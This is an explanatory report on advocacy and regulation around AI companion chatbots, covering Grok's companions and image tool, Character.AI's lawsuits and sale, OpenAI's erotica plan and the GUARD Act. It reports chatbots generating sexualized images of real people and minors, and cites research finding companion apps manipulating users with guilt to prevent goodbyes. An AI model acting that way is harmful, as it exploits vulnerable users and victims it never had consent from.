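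The disagreement over adult users is about values as much as evidence. Alex Cardinell, whose company Nomi AI sells romantic chatbots, told Conger that many of its users are divorced or widowed and that a chatbot can be a safer way to explore desire. He has a commercial interest, but his point is reasonable, and NCOSE's tests don't refute it. They show that Grok's limits on violence and children were too weak, which a company could fix while still allowing consensual adult themes.

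### Spicy images and real victims

xAI also used "spicy" as the name of a setting in Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. RAINN's *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse* quotes Jess Weatherbed of The Verge, who got topless videos of Taylor Swift on first using the tool, without asking for nudity. RAINN is a large US organization against sexual violence. Images like these harm an identifiable person who never agreed to them, so people who would defend an adult's right to talk to Ani have no reason to defend them.

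That helped NCOSE find allies. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Renews Urgent Call for Enforcement Against xAI* lists 15 groups behind a complaint about Grok Imagine, including NCOSE and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The complaint's first version went to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and federal prosecutors.

The groups renewed it in January 2026, after users began asking Grok's account on X to undress people in photographs. Some of the sexualized images it produced depicted minors, and Common Sense Media cites a Bloomberg figure of nearly 6,700 sexualized images an hour early that month.

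On January 7 NCOSE (2026) called on the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate X. Dani Pinter, its chief legal officer, pointed out that federal law can cover AI-generated abuse material, for example when it depicts an identifiable child. That was a sound basis for an investigation. She also suggested that X might have violated the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law on intimate images, by failing to remove such pictures. This ground was weaker, because platforms' duty to remove them on request became enforceable only in May 2026 (D.C. Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*).

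On January 16, NCOSE's *Sexual Exploitation is Exploding via Artificial Intelligence; Congress Needs to Act* (2026) used the scandal to call for eight bills. They included the GUARD Act, a bill to end Section 230, and one to renew a general anti-trafficking law that has little to do with Grok.

xAI first limited image generation to paying users and then, in mid-January, restricted the editing of real people's photographs on X. The attorneys general acknowledged that its measures seemed to have reduced the volume. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) likewise found signs of safeguards on X, but Grok's website and app could still generate far more explicit images. In April NBC News found dozens of sexualized images and videos of real people that users had posted on X over the previous month. A journalist's search and an hourly estimate aren't comparable, but the flood on X had probably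 shrunk a great deal without stopping.

### The 2026 Dirty Dozen List

NCOSE put Grok on its Dirty Dozen List for the first time on March 31, 2026, with separate entries for X and the Apple App Store. Daily Citizen's *Zuckerberg, Grok, Messaging Platforms Dominate 2026 Dirty Dozen List* (2026) reports that McNamara tried the adult companions herself and found that they would take part in fantasies about rape and trafficking and, over multiple prompts, about child sexual abuse. Her description has the same limits as the test of Ani the year before, but it suggests the safeguard was still failing.

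The list, as quoted in WORD FM's *TikTok, Snapchat, Grok Among 12 Targeted in Report on Sexual Exploitation Risks*, accuses xAI of intentionally programming Ani and Valentine for sexually explicit conversations. The leaked instructions support the accusation for Ani. The list also claims that Grok "builds chatbots to normalize rape", but neither the instructions nor the tests establish that purpose. Setting loose limits on a chatbot meant for explicit conversations is negligent, because some of those conversations will be about rape, and NCOSE could have made that charge with the evidence it had.

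### Investigations, lawsuits and the app in late 2026

Officials have mostly focused on Grok's sexual images. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January 2026. California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). The attorneys general who wrote jointly to xAI that month did mention roleplay. They wrote that xAI had "purposefully developed its text models to engage in explicit exchanges", as quoted by Social Media Today.

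On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia accuses the companies of removing standard safeguards, marketing a spicy mode "built to produce nudity" and misleading the public about the fixes. Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation. The suits draw heavily on investigative journalism, which suggests that reporting contributed more to the states' case than NCOSE's tests did.

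xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, responded that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the image tool. Musk had likewise warned in January that such users would face consequences. In July 2026 the company sued one of them while facing lawsuits over the same kind of material itself, as Masnick and Bode, in *grok*, their Techdirt page on the chatbot, recount. Blaming users is a partial answer on the images, since somebody did ask for them. It doesn't work for Ani, which was explicit because xAI had written instructions for it to be.

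The companions remained available after the scandal. In spring 2026 NCOSE was still describing Ani and Valentine as current products. TechDevNotes' *Grok* has a copy of the App Store listing from May, which advertises "AI Companions" and gives a 16+ rating, up from 12+ at Ani's launch and 13+ in January. The change to 13+ may mean little, because Apple had replaced its 12+ and 17+ categories with 13+, 16+ and 18+. The 16+ rating is stricter, but it still allows 16- and 17-year-olds to use an app whose best-known companion is for adults. Protect Young Eyes' *Grok App Review* gives the same Apple rating and lists Google's as Teen.

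SpaceXSI has a strong reason to refuse what NCOSE asked for in April. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) relays a report that sexual and other "not safe for work" uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic.

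## From October 2025: Character.AI, ChatGPT erotica and the demand for age limits

xAI kept its adult companions, but Character.AI did much of what NCOSE had been asking for. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat, the main use of its app, for everyone under 18. By then it had been fighting lawsuits from parents for a year.

### The case against Character.AI

Character.AI lets users create personas and publish them for other people to talk to. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide that February. Her complaint alleged that a manipulative, humanlike chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to the summary in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026).

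No court decided whether that was true. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. She also declined to rule, at that stage, that a chatbot's words are speech protected by the First Amendment. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so her ruling isn't evidence of what happened to Sewell. The parties settled, and the court dismissed the case in October 2026.

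In September 2025, two child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, released the broadest test of Character.AI. Adult researchers spent 50 hours talking to its personas on accounts registered to children and counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. They classified 296 as grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation and addiction, 98 as violence and harm to self or others, 58 as mental health risks, and 44 as racism and hate speech.

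The total counts a persona that insists it is a real person the same as one that starts a sexual scene with a child. The 296 is therefore the more useful number, and at about six an hour it is still very high. The researchers chose the personas and topics, so an ordinary 13-year-old might encounter much less. But the groups reported how long they tested and how they sorted the results, which NCOSE did not do for its test of Ani. They also used child accounts, so a false birth date can't explain what they found.

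### The end of open-ended chat for teenagers

Character.AI announced the change on October 29, 2025, and planned to complete it by November 25. Until then, teenagers could chat for at most two hours a day. The company said it would estimate users' ages with its own software and an outside service. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company describing the measures as "more conservative than our peers."

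NCOSE responded the next day. In NCOSE's *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* (2025), Haley McNamara called the decision "wise" but said that its effectiveness was yet to be seen. She said that minors had "allegedly" died after using the chatbot. NCOSE's podcast page *MAJOR Changes Coming to Character.AI* called the change "surprising and encouraging" but wrongly said it would restrict the platform to adults. Minors lost open-ended chat but kept their accounts. A year later, according to the state attorneys general whom Giella cites, more than 2.1 million of the company's 21 million US accounts still belonged to registered minors.

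McNamara urged OpenAI, xAI and Meta to do the same, and said that chatbots should be restricted for minors until companies could prove them safe. Teenagers would lose little if this applied only to Ani or Meta's celebrity personas, but they would lose a great deal with ChatGPT, because people use its open-ended chat for everything, including help with algebra. The rule suits companion chatbots, but NCOSE also applied it to a general assistant without explaining how teenagers would go on using the assistant.

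OpenAI instead launched a version of ChatGPT in August 2026 for users it identifies as 13 to 17. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that this version has tighter limits on explicit sexual content, is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, and offers study help that guides students toward an answer. This removes much of what makes a chatbot a companion but keeps its use as a tutor. Whether it works depends on how well OpenAI identifies teenagers and how well the limits hold up in long conversations, where Grok's Good Rudi failed.

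### Settlements, bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in principle to settle with her and several other families. Two months later, NCOSE put Character.AI on its Watch List, a milder rebuke than the Dirty Dozen List. NCOSE acknowledged the settlements and the new limits on minors, and said it would monitor how well the safeguards worked. That was reasonable treatment of a company that had largely complied, although NCOSE cited no test of the new age checks in the entry.

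On October 12, 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware. Its notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), attributes the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". These could include the lawsuits, the loss of teenage users or the cost of running the models, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence that an age limit ruins a companion chatbot business.

The company's assets included its users' private conversations. More than 40 attorneys general objected to the proposed sale. They argued that the buyer would have no duty to honor requests to delete data. They also argued that the chats were linked to user profiles, IP addresses and risk scores the company gave flagged users.

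*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the models. Its bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The investment firm Octave Advisors is backing the bidder. Disney won a separate license to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Neither deal is final, and the court will hold its hearing on December 7 and 8.

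The company says it won't transfer under-18 accounts or their data to Smirks and Pangs. This addresses an important concern of the attorneys general, but it protects only the children Character.AI knows are under 18. If a 14-year-old passed as an adult, their chats will presumably transfer with the adult accounts. Jones adds that deleting a child's conversations doesn't remove whatever a model learned from them. He notes that the Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data, and he wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI trained its models.

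### OpenAI's plan for erotica

On October 14, 2025, two weeks before Character.AI's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users with mental health problems and now had better tools to protect them. He presented the change as part of treating adults like adults. After an outcry, he added that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

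NCOSE (2025) called on OpenAI the next day to reverse the plan. NCOSE's main demand of X eight days earlier had been strict age verification for Grok's sexual chatbot. OpenAI was proposing to put its sexual content behind such a check, but NCOSE still objected. McNamara called age verification "a good step" but said these tools had "documented harms to adults as well." The dispute with OpenAI therefore depended on the argument that these tools harm adults in a way that the disputes with Meta and xAI did not.

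Some of her other points were sound. OpenAI had not defined "erotica", and a short story differs a good deal from a persona that acts as a jealous girlfriend. She also said that other chatbots had pushed sexually violent text on users who asked them to stop. A company could fix that, and Grok's weak limits, without banning erotica. Her complaint that sexual chatbots are "data-harvesting tools" also applies to many non-sexual chatbots, though the Character.AI sale makes it harder to dismiss.

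OpenAI did not launch the feature in December. After several delays, it still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica. NCOSE has the result it wanted for now. The column attributes the delay to a series of unresolved challenges, and there is no good evidence that NCOSE's pressure was decisive.

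### Does the research show harm to adults?

McNamara relied on two findings. Harvard researchers had found companion chatbots manipulating their users, and adults who use romantic or sexual AI, "especially young men", report more depression and less satisfaction with life.

The Harvard work, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined how six popular companion apps replied to 1,200 goodbyes. Around two in five replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss by leaving. The paper also reports experiments in which about 3,300 US adults were randomly assigned different kinds of farewell, so the results can show cause. The manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

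That large multiple starts from a very low baseline, because people who have said goodbye normally stop typing. The participants stayed mostly out of curiosity or annoyance, and many disliked the experience. The study didn't measure whether anyone became depressed or dependent, the harms McNamara went on to warn about. One of the six apps, a wellness product, used no such tactics. This suggests that a company can leave them out and that a regulator could forbid them for users of every age, whether or not the chatbot talks about sex.

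The depression claim appears to come from *Counterfeit Connections* (2025), a survey of about 3,000 US adults by researchers at Brigham Young University. Roughly one in five respondents, and nearly one in three young men, had chatted with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner. These users reported more depression and lower life satisfaction. But the researchers questioned people only once, so the survey can't establish whether the depression or the chatbot use came first. Depressed and lonely people may turn to an AI partner, and a divorce or job loss could lead to both depression and chatbot use.

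A four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, published in 2025, addresses the question somewhat more directly. Almost 1,000 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so the link with heavy use is again only a correlation. The trial also tested a general assistant, not a sexual companion.

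Other evidence, some of it from the same Harvard researcher, suggests that companion chatbots can help people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The relief recurred over a week of daily sessions. A week is far too short to reveal dependence, and the study wasn't about sexual roleplay, but it still makes NCOSE's general picture of harm look one-sided.

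A companion chatbot may well comfort most people who try it and harm a minority who use it for hours a day. Settling this for sexual chatbots would require a study that follows users for months and compares them with similar non-users, and nobody has yet run one. Until someone does, the phrase "documented harms to adults" is too strong. NCOSE could fairly say that the risk is plausible and that companies have a commercial reason not to look for it.

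### What the GUARD Act would do

NCOSE has had more success in Congress with the case for protecting minors, which doesn't depend on this research. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act the same week as Character.AI's announcement, and NCOSE endorsed the bill immediately.

As introduced, the bill defines an AI companion as a chatbot that gives adaptive, humanlike answers and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic conversation. Companies would have to keep minors from using any chatbot that meets this definition, even one that never produces sexual content. This matches NCOSE's view that emotional attachment is itself a danger.

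The age checks would apply much more widely, to all chatbots, according to Medill (2026), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school. A typed birth date would not be enough. In the original text, companies would also have to freeze existing accounts until they had checked the user's age. Chatbots would have to disclose to users of all ages that they are not human and have no professional credentials.

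According to NCOSE, the bill's criminal provisions would impose fines of up to $100,000 for creating or providing chatbots that solicit or exploit minors, or that promote suicide, self-harm or violence. A single fine of that size would be negligible for a company as large as Meta. The deterrent effect would depend on whether prosecutors could charge each affected child or conversation separately, and on how much the company feared a criminal conviction.

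The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley’s office. In June it was waiting for a full Senate vote, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). The House passed its own package of child-safety measures on June 29, which PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes as differing from the Senate's versions. In August another Senate committee advanced four proposals, some of them on chatbots. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Unless both chambers pass the GUARD Act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its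 sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The dispute over age verification

Events have strengthened the privacy objection more than any other. To keep minors from AI companions, the bill would make every adult prove their age before asking a chatbot anything, including questions about an illness or a failing marriage. The Character.AI auction shows that such conversations can end up in a bankruptcy sale when a company fails. As introduced, the bill would require companies to collect only the data needed for an age check and bar them from selling or transferring it. That would help protect identity documents, but it would not keep the conversations out of a bankruptcy sale.

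The bill also raises concerns about adults' speech. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision on age checks concerned websites with a large share of pornography. Most of what people ask a general chatbot isn't pornographic, so courts may be less willing to let Congress require an identity check to use one. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups also consider the bill's language too broad. The definition of a companion, for example, leaves it unclear whether a chatbot that can comfort a user after a bad day, as ChatGPT can, was "designed" to simulate emotional interaction. A cautious company might exclude teenagers from the whole product.

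In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans failed for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose donors include technology companies, but her worry is real, because the GUARD Act would stop a shy teenager from practicing conversation with a harmless persona.

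Supporters answer that companies have already had their chance to choose their own safeguards. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" Senator Blumenthal said at the committee session, in remarks his office published. Meta's history supports him, since the company allowed sexual roleplay with minors despite warnings from its staff. Narrow wording has risks too, because a definition loose enough that it might cover ChatGPT is also harder for companies to avoid. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have been trying to get some of their key products exempted from state bills.

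The stronger reply is that the bill bars minors only from companions, so they could still use a homework assistant. If OpenAI's teenage version really doesn't pretend to have feelings, the company has a decent argument that the ban doesn't cover it. The bill is more moderate than NCOSE's own demand that minors lose open-ended chat altogether. Congress could make the bill safer still by stating that a general assistant with such limits isn't a companion, and by requiring age checks only for companions and sexual content. Adults could then ask a general assistant about an illness without showing identification.

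### State laws and the federal moratorium

States have mostly regulated what chatbots may produce rather than banning companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to filter sexually explicit content for minors, disclose that the user is talking to an AI, and detect signs of suicidal thinking. Washington has passed a similar law. PYMNTS cites 464 state bills since 2025 on chatbot safeguards and on AI in areas such as health care. Rules like California's address the failure that testers found in Good Rudi, Grok's companion for teenagers.

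NCOSE has opposed a federal moratorium that would stop states from enforcing AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, but the idea has returned in other forms. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 draft by Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws while giving AI companies a legal duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models.

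The companies' complaint about conflicting rules has some merit, especially for small developers who can't afford to follow dozens of them. But Congress hasn't yet passed the GUARD Act. If it overrode state laws first, children in California and Washington could lose the filters they already have before any federal rule replaced them.
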